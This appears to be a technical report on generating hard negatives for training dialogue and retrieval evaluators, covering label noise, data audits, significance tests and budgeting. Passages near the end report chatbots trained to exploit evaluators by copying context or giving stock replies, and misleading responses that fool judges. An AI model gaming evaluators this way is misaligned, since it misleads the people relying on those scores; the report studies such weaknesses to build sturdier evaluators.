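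Even a few wrong labels can have a large effect late in training. In a classifier, each negative pushes scores down with a strength equal to its current score. Suppose an evaluator already gives acceptable replies 0.95 and bad ones 0.05. If 4.2% of the negatives are acceptable, as Lee and colleagues' checkers found for PNEG, those replies contribute 0.042 × 0.95 = 0.040 to the average push, and the others contribute 0.958 × 0.05 = 0.048. So 4.2% of the negatives supply 45% of the push, which wrongly lowers the scores of acceptable replies.

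The effect on the final scores depends on how many negatives there are. Suppose each context has one good reply and *k* hard negatives, a share ε of which are acceptable, and the evaluator can't tell these from the good reply. The loss on all of them together is lowest at

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + k\varepsilon}$$

The next table uses *k* = 5.

| Negatives | Share acceptable | Share of the push from wrong labels | Final score of a good reply |
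|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, DailyDialog++ | 1.4% | 21% | 0.93 |
| PNEG | 4.2% | 45% | 0.83 |
| Damaged creative writing | 40.6% | 93% | 0.33 |

In the last row, the evaluator would reject good replies at the usual cutoff of 0.5. A lower cutoff would help if the scores of all good replies fell by the same amount, but the scores of those most like the mislabelled ones would fall more.

Mined negatives have the same problem. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to find relevant passages among the mined negatives in search datasets, then GPT-4o to check them. The reported share of queries with at least one false negative ranged from about 3% in one dataset to 56% in MS MARCO, though the paper's own counts for MS MARCO imply 67%. Each MS MARCO query had 25 negatives, and most affected queries had only one or two false ones, so probably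 nearer 5% of the individual negatives were mislabelled.

Relabelling the false negatives as good worked better than deleting them. The average search score was 0.508 with the original data, 0.506 after removing every affected query, 0.511 after removing only the false negatives, and 0.515 after relabelling them. Relabelling would also help a dialogue evaluator by putting some machine-written text among the good replies.

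Relabelling negatives can make search results worse if the model doing it is too weak. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used open models to review ten mined negatives per query. On average, Qwen3-32B relabelled 1.6 of them as good and removed another 2.2 as doubtful, which raised the search score from 0.508 to 0.521. The smaller Qwen3-8B changed nearly twice as many, and the score fell to 0.501. Even the larger model agreed only modestly with people (Cohen's kappa was 0.373, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), so its counts are a rough guide to how many labels were wrong.

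A separate auditor, like the one in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation*, removes some false negatives but also misses some faults. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between a repaired answer and one that was still faulty. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the fault without help, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed a hint. Such an auditor may therefore discard some of the subtlest valid negatives.

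### Vague, repetitive and narrow negatives

Zhang and colleagues also grouped all the texts by their vectors and found that 24% of the simple prompt's negatives fell into clusters that contained only generated negatives. No other kind of text formed clusters of its own. Generic, encyclopedia-like passages made up 88.8% of these isolated negatives, compared with 63.8% of the other generated negatives. The isolated negatives also tended to give background information, whereas the better ones more often gave a wrong name or date. The improved prompt reduced the isolated share to 3%.

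Over three runs, 1,085 of the 2,000 queries had an isolated negative at least once, but only 281 had one every time. The fault was therefore not tied to particular queries, and discarding a vague negative and generating another should often work.

The negatives in *Don't Retrieve, Generate* had the opposite fault: they were near-copies of the correct text. Search models trained on negatives from language models with 4, 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters scored 0.282, 0.247, 0.314 and 0.290, respectively. Adding all four models' negatives to BM25's gave 0.343, below the 0.359 for BM25's alone. Feeding a generator its own output also failed to substitute for variety in PNEG, where the score fell by almost four points.

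Language models and people often disagree about which negatives are hard, which is a problem when a model is asked to keep only the hard ones. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (Lyu, Tang et al., 2026) compares a model's labels for 150 query–document pairs with the votes of seven people. They agreed on 91.3% of pairs when labeling documents only as relevant or irrelevant, but on 68.7% when the labels were relevant, hard negative and easy negative. Of the 47 disagreements on the three-way labels, 34 were about difficulty. The human annotators also agreed less with one another on these labels. The score from the evaluator in training is probably a better measure of difficulty, since it determines how much a negative will change that evaluator.

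Negatives can be hard and varied and still miss whole types of error. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) describes negatives for code completion generated from a list of four error types, which leaves out some common mistakes, such as counting one step too far. The fine-tuned model matched the correct code exactly on more than 60% of a test built around the same four types, but on only about 4% of real edits by programmers. The real edits were also harder in other ways, so missing error types explain only part of the gap. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, also recommends caution, because synthetic errors reflect the procedure that made them and may not match the errors models make naturally. Collecting a few dozen real mistakes before writing the generation prompt would at least reveal the largest omissions.

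### Four checks on the data

1. **Train a classifier to guess the source of each text.** Show it the responses without their contexts, then train a second classifier to guess which are good. If there are equal numbers of good and bad responses, accuracy well above 50% on the second task means that the text alone gives away the label. A recognisable source matters only when it goes together with the label. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) adds a paraphrase test, which checks whether reward models still pick the right response after both have been reworded. Developers can also have the generator rewrite some good replies, and see whether the evaluator's scores fall.

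2. **Audit a sample blind.** Mix generated negatives with good responses, hide the labels, and have at least two people decide whether each response is acceptable. Someone who knows that every item is supposed to be bad may agree too easily. If 4 of 100 negatives turn out to be acceptable, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 9.8%. With 12 of 300, the range narrows to 2.3% to 6.9%. Each type of prompt needs its own sample, given the difference between code and creative writing.

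3. **Track the loss separately by source.** A warning sign is a loss that drops almost to zero on generated negatives while staying high on human-written or mined ones. Genuine learning also lowers the loss, so it helps to keep some human-written hard negatives out of training and follow their loss as well. If it does not fall, the evaluator has probably learned the source. Individual negatives whose loss stays high to the end are good candidates for relabelling.

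4. **Generate positives and negatives with the same model.** If the good replies come from people, the generator can reword them without changing their meaning. Both sides should have similar lengths and formatting. A request for a bad answer can still leave traces, as it did when Nie and colleagues' crowdworkers wrote contradictions on purpose, so the first check remains necessary. Using one writer also helps with a smaller bias that Malik and colleagues measured: reward models tend to favour text from the language model they were built on. When that model writes both responses, neither gets the advantage.

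## Testing whether the new negatives helped

Negatives can pass every check on the data and still not improve the evaluator. To test whether they help, a developer has to train one evaluator with the new negatives and one without them, then compare how well each agrees with human judgments.

### A comparison that changes only the negatives

Most of the experiments so far changed something else along with the source of the negatives. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, for example, the automatic methods could cover more contexts than the human-written negatives did. A fairer procedure has five steps:

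1. Choose the contexts first, and keep only those for which every source can supply negatives.
2. Give each training set the same good replies and the same number of negatives per context. If some of the negatives are random, use the same random ones in every set.
3. Start from the same pretrained model, and put equal effort into tuning it for each set. Blair and colleagues' hard pairs lost part of their lead once the easy pairs had their own settings.
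4. Train several evaluators on each set with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Gupta and colleagues trained each BERT evaluator five times but published only the averages, so the size of the differences between runs is unknown.
5. Test on responses from systems that supplied no training data, good or bad. Several people should rate these responses, and nobody should use the ratings to choose settings.

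### Why a test made of hard negatives is not enough

If the bad replies in a test come from the same annotators or the same prompt as the training negatives, an evaluator can do well by learning the patterns typical of that source. This probably happened with the human-written negatives in Gupta and colleagues' accuracy test. The choice of test negatives can also raise or lower an evaluator's absolute score.

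*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) measured this for models that match images with captions. Some negatives came from two test sets, SVO-Probes and SugarCrepe, and differed from the correct item in a chosen detail, such as the verb. The others were wrong items that six models returned in their top ten results when searching the whole collection. The researchers then checked how often each model scored a negative below the correct item, changing only the source of the negative.

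| Test set | Negatives made for the test | Wrong results from other models |
|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | 85–96% | 77–88% |
| SugarCrepe | 91–98% | 97–100% |

(Each range covers the six models. The SugarCrepe figures are for image queries only.)

On SVO-Probes, real search errors were harder than the purpose-made negatives for every model. Ten search errors lowered accuracy as much as 209 to 431 random items did. On SugarCrepe, the purpose-made negatives were harder, perhaps because its creators had removed those that a model could reject without seeing the image. A language model, o3, labelled the SugarCrepe search results and failed to recognise about a third of the correct ones. Those mistakes can't explain why the search errors were easier there, because they would make the search errors look harder than they were.

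Beňová and colleagues also found no link between whether a model scored the correct item above all of a query's purpose-made negatives and whether it put a correct item first in a full search. The top result was correct for 52–91% of the queries where a model passed the first test and 53–86% of those where it failed. Only 14 to 35 queries were in the failed group, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

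For text, the LLMBar test set contains both human-made and model-made cases. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built it for *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It has 419 pairs of answers, and in each pair only one answer follows the instruction. The table shows how often two evaluators of the time, one of them a reward model trained on human preferences, picked the right answer.

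| Part of LLMBar | Pairs | Source of the wrong answer | GPT-4, plain prompt | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference data | 93.5% | 70.0% |
| Neighbor | 134 | An existing answer to a similar instruction | 64.2% | 38.1% |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to an instruction that GPT-4 had altered | 76.6% | 30.4% |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, asked for a bad answer | 76.6% | 51.1% |
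| Manual | 46 | Zeng and colleagues themselves | 75.0% | 32.6% |

GPT-4 scored about the same on the human-made pairs as on two of the three model-made kinds. But there were only 46 human-made pairs, so its score on them has a margin of error of about 12 points. Zeng and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage on the answers it wrote.

ChatGPT did worse than chance on the adversarial parts, partly because the researchers had run ChatGPT-based evaluators on every candidate pair and dropped the pairs that most of those evaluators got right. A developer who collects test cases from the old evaluator's mistakes creates the same problem, because the new evaluator will look better even if it makes just as many mistakes elsewhere.

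One advantage of tests like LLMBar over human ratings is that people agree more on the answers. Two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of LLMBar's pairs, whereas people agreed on only 63% in MT-Bench. Random disagreement lowers every evaluator's correlation with human ratings, which makes real differences harder to detect but shouldn't favour one evaluator over another. A shared human bias, such as a liking for long answers, is worse because it raises the scores of evaluators with the same bias.

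Ratings of real outputs should be the main measure, because those outputs contain each kind of mistake about as often as real systems make it, while a set of hard negatives contains the mistakes its makers thought of. A test on hard negatives is still useful as a second measure, especially if the negatives come from a source that neither training set used.

### Could the difference be chance?

The significance tests Gupta and colleagues published each cover one evaluator's correlation with the 1,500 human ratings. They show that the evaluators' scores correlate with the ratings, but not that one evaluator is better than another.

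Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, recommend the Williams test for this purpose. It compares two correlations measured on the same ratings. Write *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* for the two evaluators' correlations with the human ratings, *r<sub>AB</sub>* for the correlation between the evaluators' own scores, and *n* for the number of ratings. Then

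$$t = \frac{(r_A - r_B)\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{AB})}}{\sqrt{2K\,\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_A+r_B)^2}{4}(1-r_{AB})^3}}$$

$$K = 1 - r_A^2 - r_B^2 - r_{AB}^2 + 2\,r_A\,r_B\,r_{AB}$$

If the evaluators were equally good, *t* would follow Student's distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom. With 1,500 ratings, it would then fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. The test needs *r<sub>AB</sub>* because when two evaluators give similar scores, the choice of replies affects both their results in much the same way. A small gap between them is therefore stronger evidence that one is better than the same gap would be between two evaluators that seldom agree.

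Gupta and colleagues did not publish *r<sub>AB</sub>*, so we have to assume a value to calculate *t*. If it is 0.7 for the keyword method (a Pearson correlation of 0.382) and human writing (0.348), then *K* = 1 − 0.146 − 0.121 − 0.490 + 0.186 = 0.429. The numerator is 0.034 × √(1,499 × 1.7) = 1.716 and the denominator is √(0.859 + 0.004) = 0.929, so *t* is 1.85. The next table gives *t* for three assumed values of *r<sub>AB</sub>*.

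| Comparison | *r<sub>AB</sub>* = 0.5 | *r<sub>AB</sub>* = 0.7 | *r<sub>AB</sub>* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword method against human-written (0.382 and 0.348) | 1.44 | 1.85 | 2.26 |
| Human-written against random (0.348 and 0.296) | 2.16 | 2.77 | 3.39 |
| Keyword method against random (0.382 and 0.296) | 3.61 | 4.64 | 5.69 |

Both kinds of hard negatives beat random ones at all three values. The z-statistic for the keyword method's lead over human writing passes 1.96 only if the two evaluators' scores have a correlation of about 0.73 or more. A correlation that high is quite possible, because the evaluators share a pretrained model and half their negatives, but nobody outside the project can check. It is therefore unclear whether generated negatives did better than human-written ones here.

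The true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows. The test treats all 1,500 ratings as independent, but some of the replies answer the same conversation. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) uses the dataset that supplied 700 of the ratings and describes it as 100 conversations with nine replies each. If the 1,500 ratings carried only as much information as 750 independent ones, 1.85 would shrink to about 1.3. The test also treats the two evaluators as fixed, ignoring variation between training runs.

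*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) raises another problem with the Williams test, which assumes normally distributed scores and may not suit ratings of individual texts. Classifiers like these often give scores near 0 or 1, which is far from a normal distribution. A bootstrap avoids this assumption. It draws conversations at random with replacement, keeps all the replies to each one, recalculates both correlations, and repeats this thousands of times. If one evaluator has the higher correlation in nearly every sample, the difference is unlikely to be luck.

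Small gaps take many ratings to detect. A team would need roughly 3,400 independent ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.034 between correlations of this size if *r<sub>AB</sub>* is 0.7, and about 5,700 if it is 0.5. Even large gaps can be inconclusive with 40 dialogues. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, one language model's scores had a correlation of 0.309 with a human rater's, compared with 0.015 for BLEU, but the Williams test of the difference gave a *p*-value of 0.18.

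Testing many sources at once creates the opposite risk. Seven sources make 21 pairs, so about one pair would pass the 5% threshold by luck even if all seven were equally good. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) correct for this in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which multiplies the *k*-th smallest of *m* *p*-values by *m*/*k*.

### Evaluators that agree with people but are easy to fool

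An evaluator can agree well with human ratings and still give high scores to responses that any person would reject, because such responses seldom appear among the rated ones. Vasselli and colleagues tested for this by using simple rules to make 20 misleading responses per conversation. The rules put a tag such as "teacher:" in front of the reference reply, scrambled it, replaced it with a stock phrase, or repeated the previous message.

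The table shows results on DailyDialog. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation based on how many pairs of responses the evaluator and the human raters put in the same order. The other columns show how often a misleading response did at least as well as the reference.

| Evaluator | Kendall's τ with human ratings | Speaker tag | Repeated context | Average of four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole-number scores | 0.562 | 27% | 6% | 10% |
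| GPT-4, weighted scores | 0.526 | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted scores | 0.488 | 1% | 39% | 12% |
| UniEval | 0.349 | 7% | 76% | 23% |

A weighted score averages the scores from 1 to 5 according to the probability that the model gives each one. Using weighted scores made GPT-4 much harder to fool, although its correlation with human ratings fell slightly. Part of the improvement comes from having fewer ties, because whole-number scoring often gives the tagged and untagged replies the same score, and a tie counts against the evaluator. Ties can't explain why, with weighted scores, repeated context fooled GPT-3.5 about eight times as often as GPT-4, even though their correlations with human ratings were only 0.04 apart.

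UniEval, a trained evaluator with about 800 million parameters, was fooled by repeated context in 76% of cases on DailyDialog but only 4% on TopicalChat. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that TopicalChat's longer replies make repetition easier to spot. UniEval's training data also came from TopicalChat, so a developer who tested it only on that dataset would have missed the weakness.

Judges of factual answers have a similar problem. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, report on a shared task in which LLM judges scored answers about a given text from 0 to 100. One test paired questions with answers to other questions, which should have scored close to 0. Gemma-3-27b's average score fell from 82.9 for genuine answers to 67.4 or 59.4 for mismatched ones, while Mistral-7b's fell only from 62.5 to 58.8 or 57.7. Each model has two possible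 averages for mismatched answers because the paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which results belong to this test.

Both judges still scored experts' answers higher than those of the competing systems, with averages of 94.7 against 81.5 for Gemma and 72.7 against 62.2 for Mistral. A developer who checked only these averages would have thought the judges worked. The altered-request method produces off-question answers, so training on such negatives may well help, though Šindelář and Bojar did not try it.

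In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to maximise the scores of several dialogue evaluators. In most cases, it learned to copy the context, give the same reply to everything, or fill a template with words from the context. MAUDE, one of the evaluators, gave human replies on DailyDialog an average score of 0.898, but gave 0.985 to "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?", whatever the conversation was about.

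One part of the USR evaluator learns to pick out real replies. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.561 with human ratings on DailyDialog, the highest of the six scores tested, but it rated copied context higher (0.998 out of 1) than human replies (0.928). It had trained on random negatives, which almost never repeat the context, so it hadn't learned that a copy is a bad reply. Hard negatives should help with this particular problem, as PNEG's did in the PersonaChat test with copied lines.

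Deriu and colleagues found these tricks by search, without guessing them in advance. Running the same search against the old and new evaluators would show whether the new negatives removed a weakness or only replaced it with another.

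## Dividing a budget between people and models

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between writing negatives, checking them and testing the evaluator. Generating negatives with an LLM now costs so little that most of the budget can go to checking and testing.

### The cost of human writing

The DailyDialog++ procedure needs a writer, two validators and a final checker for every response. If these jobs take *t<sub>w</sub>*, *t<sub>v</sub>* (for each validator) and *t<sub>c</sub>* minutes, then *N* responses at an hourly wage *h* cost

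$$C = \frac{N\,(t_w + 2t_v + t_c)}{60}\,h$$

Sai and colleagues didn't publish times or pay, so this estimate assumes one minute to write a response, half a minute for each of two validations, 0.3 minutes for the final check, and pay of $20 an hour. At 2.3 minutes per response, the 57,145 hard negatives in DailyDialog++ would take about 2,190 hours and cost about $44,000.

Two of the assumptions have some support. Bartolo and colleagues' writers took about a minute per question, and Kaushik and colleagues paid the equivalent of $15 to $22.50 an hour before bonuses. The validation times are guesses. The resulting cost of 77 cents per response is nearly 13 times the six cents that Lee and colleagues' estimate implies.

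The formula also leaves out the cost of recruitment, training and rejected drafts. Wallace and colleagues' checkers rejected 30% of ordinary statements. At that rate, replacing the rejected drafts would raise the total to about $63,000.

### The cost of generating the same number

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol.

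Suppose the model writes five negatives per request, with a prompt like PNEG's. Three contexts take about 180 tokens, ten seed negatives another 180, and the instructions perhaps 240. An auditor then gives two separate verdicts on each negative. The audit's token counts are close to those in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), where the totals work out to 283 input and 388 output tokens per verdict.

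| Step | Requests | Input tokens each | Output tokens each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write five negatives per context | 11,429 | 600 | 150 | $31 |
| Judge each negative twice | 114,290 | 300 | 400 | $526 |
| Total | | | | $557 |

This is about 1.3% of the cost of human writing. The same work would cost $28 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and about $2,200 with Claude Fable 5.2. A model that reasons at length before answering would use more output tokens. If the auditor rejected half of the negatives and the program had to replace them, the cost would only double.

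Checking takes 94% of the money. The share was higher in Banerjee and colleagues' study, where a model voted 32 times on every pair of responses and judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on one dataset. An automatic auditor misses faults, so people still have to check a sample. Having two people check 300 negatives, at half a minute per negative, would add $100.

### What a fixed budget bought in chatbot training

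Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They trained chatbots directly on preferred and rejected responses, without training an evaluator, and then had a language model compare the chatbots' answers with reference answers. Their results therefore measure the quality of the chatbots' answers, not how well an evaluator agrees with people.

They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. A synthetic pair cost about one cent for the helpfulness task and two cents for summarisation. In the human-labelled pairs, people's choices decided which response was better, usually between responses that already existed. For the synthetic pairs, one small model wrote both responses and another picked the better one. No response in either kind of pair was deliberately written to be bad.

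At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on helpfulness. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. Human data caught up only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three chatbots, and it never caught up on summarisation.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixtures of human and synthetic data at $13,000, spending 95% to 99% of the money on human data. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two sources used alone. For one chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B, the mixtures won 52–56% of comparisons on summarisation, compared with 72% for synthetic data alone and 59% for human data alone.

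These mixtures differ from a large generated dataset with a few human-written seeds. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that 5% of the budget buys about 64,000 helpfulness pairs, while the other 95% buys 9,500 human ones. Nobody tested adding a few hundred human examples chosen to cover what the synthetic data missed, which Banerjee and colleagues suggest as future work. The comparison may also favour synthetic data, since one language model chose the synthetic winners and another graded the chatbots. If both models favour kinds of responses that people don't, training on synthetic data would teach the chatbots to produce them.

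The source of the human labels mattered too. Chatbots trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes were worse than untrained ones, and filtering the data didn't fix this.

### Combining clean and noisy labels

Two studies from 2026 trained reward models on a mix of reliable and unreliable labels. Both used a small set of trusted labels to decide how much to rely on the rest.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, gave every training example its own weight, starting at 1. After each stretch of training, their program calculated how slightly raising each example's weight would have changed the loss on the trusted set. It then raised the weights of examples that helped and lowered the weights of those that hurt.

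They applied this to 45,000 comparisons labelled by people and 110,000 labelled by Gemini 3 Flash, whose choices matched the human ones 68.12% of the time. Training on the human labels alone gave the best reward model when all labels had equal weight, but combining both sets was best when the weights were learned. The reward models were compared by their loss on held-out human preferences, so this study, unlike Banerjee and colleagues', tests an evaluator's agreement with people.

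The trusted set for that experiment had 3,000 comparisons, but a much smaller one can work. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues had up to 6,796 trusted comparisons on science, mathematics and code. At every budget tested, using 250 of them to set the weights and training on the rest gave a lower loss than training on all of them.

The trusted set can also improve correlation directly. When Driss and colleagues chose weights to make the reward model rank chatbots as human voters do, the median Spearman correlation on chatbots left out of training rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Learning the weights takes a lot of compute, but weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved a 7-billion-parameter model.

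Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, instead estimate the chance that each label is wrong and correct the loss accordingly. The simplest case is the one that matters most for generated negatives, where the only mistake is to label a good response "bad". Call the probability of this mistake μ, and write ℓ<sub>good</sub> and ℓ<sub>bad</sub> for the response's loss under each label. A response labelled "bad" keeps its ordinary loss, and one labelled "good" gets

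$$\tilde{\ell} = \frac{\ell_{\text{good}} - \mu\,\ell_{\text{bad}}}{1-\mu}$$

A share μ of the truly good responses contributes ℓ<sub>bad</sub>, and the rest contribute the corrected loss ℓ̃. Their average loss is μℓ<sub>bad</sub> + (1 − μ)ℓ̃ = ℓ<sub>good</sub>, the same as it would have been without mistakes. The correction therefore cancels the downward push from false negatives if the estimate of μ is right.

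Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training data clean and corrupted the rest. They measured *R*², the share of the variation in correct labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model predicts worse than if it guessed the average every time.

| Dataset | No correction | Best competing method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
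| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

Most of the gain comes from correcting for noise at all, since the best competing method also achieves most of it. On UltraFeedback, the benefit levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. However, the noise was simulated, and neither study tested false negatives among generated responses.

### Labelling real outputs

A developer can also collect responses from real systems and have a language model label them, which avoids writing bad responses altogether. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 language models on 15 sets of multiple-choice, reading and mathematics questions with known answers. Another model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, compared each response with the known answer and marked it correct or incorrect.

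Eleven people checked a sample, and 97.5% of their 3,212 annotations agreed with the model's labels. A third of the disagreements concerned ambiguous answers, and people misread about as many answers as the model did.

About a million of these labels were used to train a small, 210-million-parameter evaluator. Its judgements matched Nemotron's labels on 97.7% of multiple-choice answers, 93.9% of mathematics answers and 89.2% of reading answers. The figures for a conventional program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference were 88.8%, 87.3% and 73.0%. For multiple choice and mathematics, 100,000 labels were enough, which would cost about $460 at Sonnet 5.5's prices and the token counts above, but reading questions benefited from more.

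This approach avoids several problems with generated negatives. The negatives contain mistakes that systems really make, and the same systems write the good and bad answers, so a writer's style is a less reliable clue to the label. The evaluator also performed well on answers from models left out of its training.

A reference answer makes labelling much easier. Gemini matched people on only 68% of Driss and colleagues' open-ended comparisons, although people often disagree with one another on such questions too. GPT-4 missed most of the incoherent conversations in Mendonça and colleagues' dialogue test, and an evaluator trained on its labels would have learned to accept them. Rare faults are also a problem, because a sample of real outputs may contain hardly any of them.

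### An example with $5,000

Here is one way to spend $5,000 on a dialogue evaluator, using the same wages and model prices. It assumes the developer already has conversations and chatbot replies, and it leaves out the cost of staff time and computing power for training.

| Item | Quantity | Basis | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written hard negatives | 1,000 | 2.3 minutes each | $770 | 15% |
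| Generated negatives, automatically audited | 57,145 | See above | $560 | 11% |
| Chatbot replies labelled by a model | 50,000 | One verdict each | $230 | 5% |
| Blind human audit | 1,600 responses | Two people, half a minute each | $530 | 11% |
| Human-rated test set | 5,700 replies | Three people, half a minute each | $2,850 | 57% |
| Reserve for trying out prompts | | | $60 | 1% |

Half of the human-written negatives, five for each of 100 contexts, are used for training and as seed examples. Training on that many raised DEB's detection of hard negatives by 25 points, and PNEG needed only nine seed contexts to do well on human-written negatives. The other half are kept out of training so the developer can use them to check whether the evaluator is learning to recognise bad replies or only the generator's style.

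The audit covers 300 negatives from each of four generation prompts, mixed with 400 good replies. A sample of 300 is precise enough to decide whether a prompt needs rewriting. The audited responses can also serve as the clean set for a method like Driss and colleagues' or Pan and colleagues'. They amount to nearly 3% of the generated negatives, which is about the share at which Pan and colleagues' gains levelled off.

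The test set takes more than half of the budget because detecting small differences requires many ratings. With 5,700 replies, each from a different conversation, the developer could probably detect a gap like the one between the keyword method and human writing. A developer who cares only about gaps twice as large needs about a quarter as many replies. That would free about $2,140, enough for another 2,800 human-written negatives.

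Spending the whole $5,000 on writing would buy about 6,500 negatives, with nothing left to find out whether they helped.

### When to pay for more human writing

The need to check every generated negative, rather than audit a sample, is clearest in creative writing, where people confirmed only 59.4% of the damaged answers in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample as invalid. Two half-minute checks cost 33 cents per generated negative, or 56 cents for each one that passes. A human-written negative costs 77 cents including validation, so generation saves much less here than elsewhere.

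Specialist work also justifies more human-written examples, because an automatic auditor is least reliable on faults that it couldn't have fixed without help. Training CriticGPT on bugs that programmers inserted improved its results on natural bugs too. But if an expert earns $100 an hour and needs ten minutes per example (both assumptions), $770 buys only 46 examples, so it makes sense to save experts for faults that the generator can't produce.

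For contradictions and failures of common sense, paying people to label real chatbot replies is probably better than paying them to write new ones, because contradictions written on purpose are more obvious than those chatbots make. Replies that merely borrow words from the context need little human writing beyond the seed examples, since PNEG closed about 95% of the gap for this type. For empty or truncated responses, simple rules like those in MetricX are enough.
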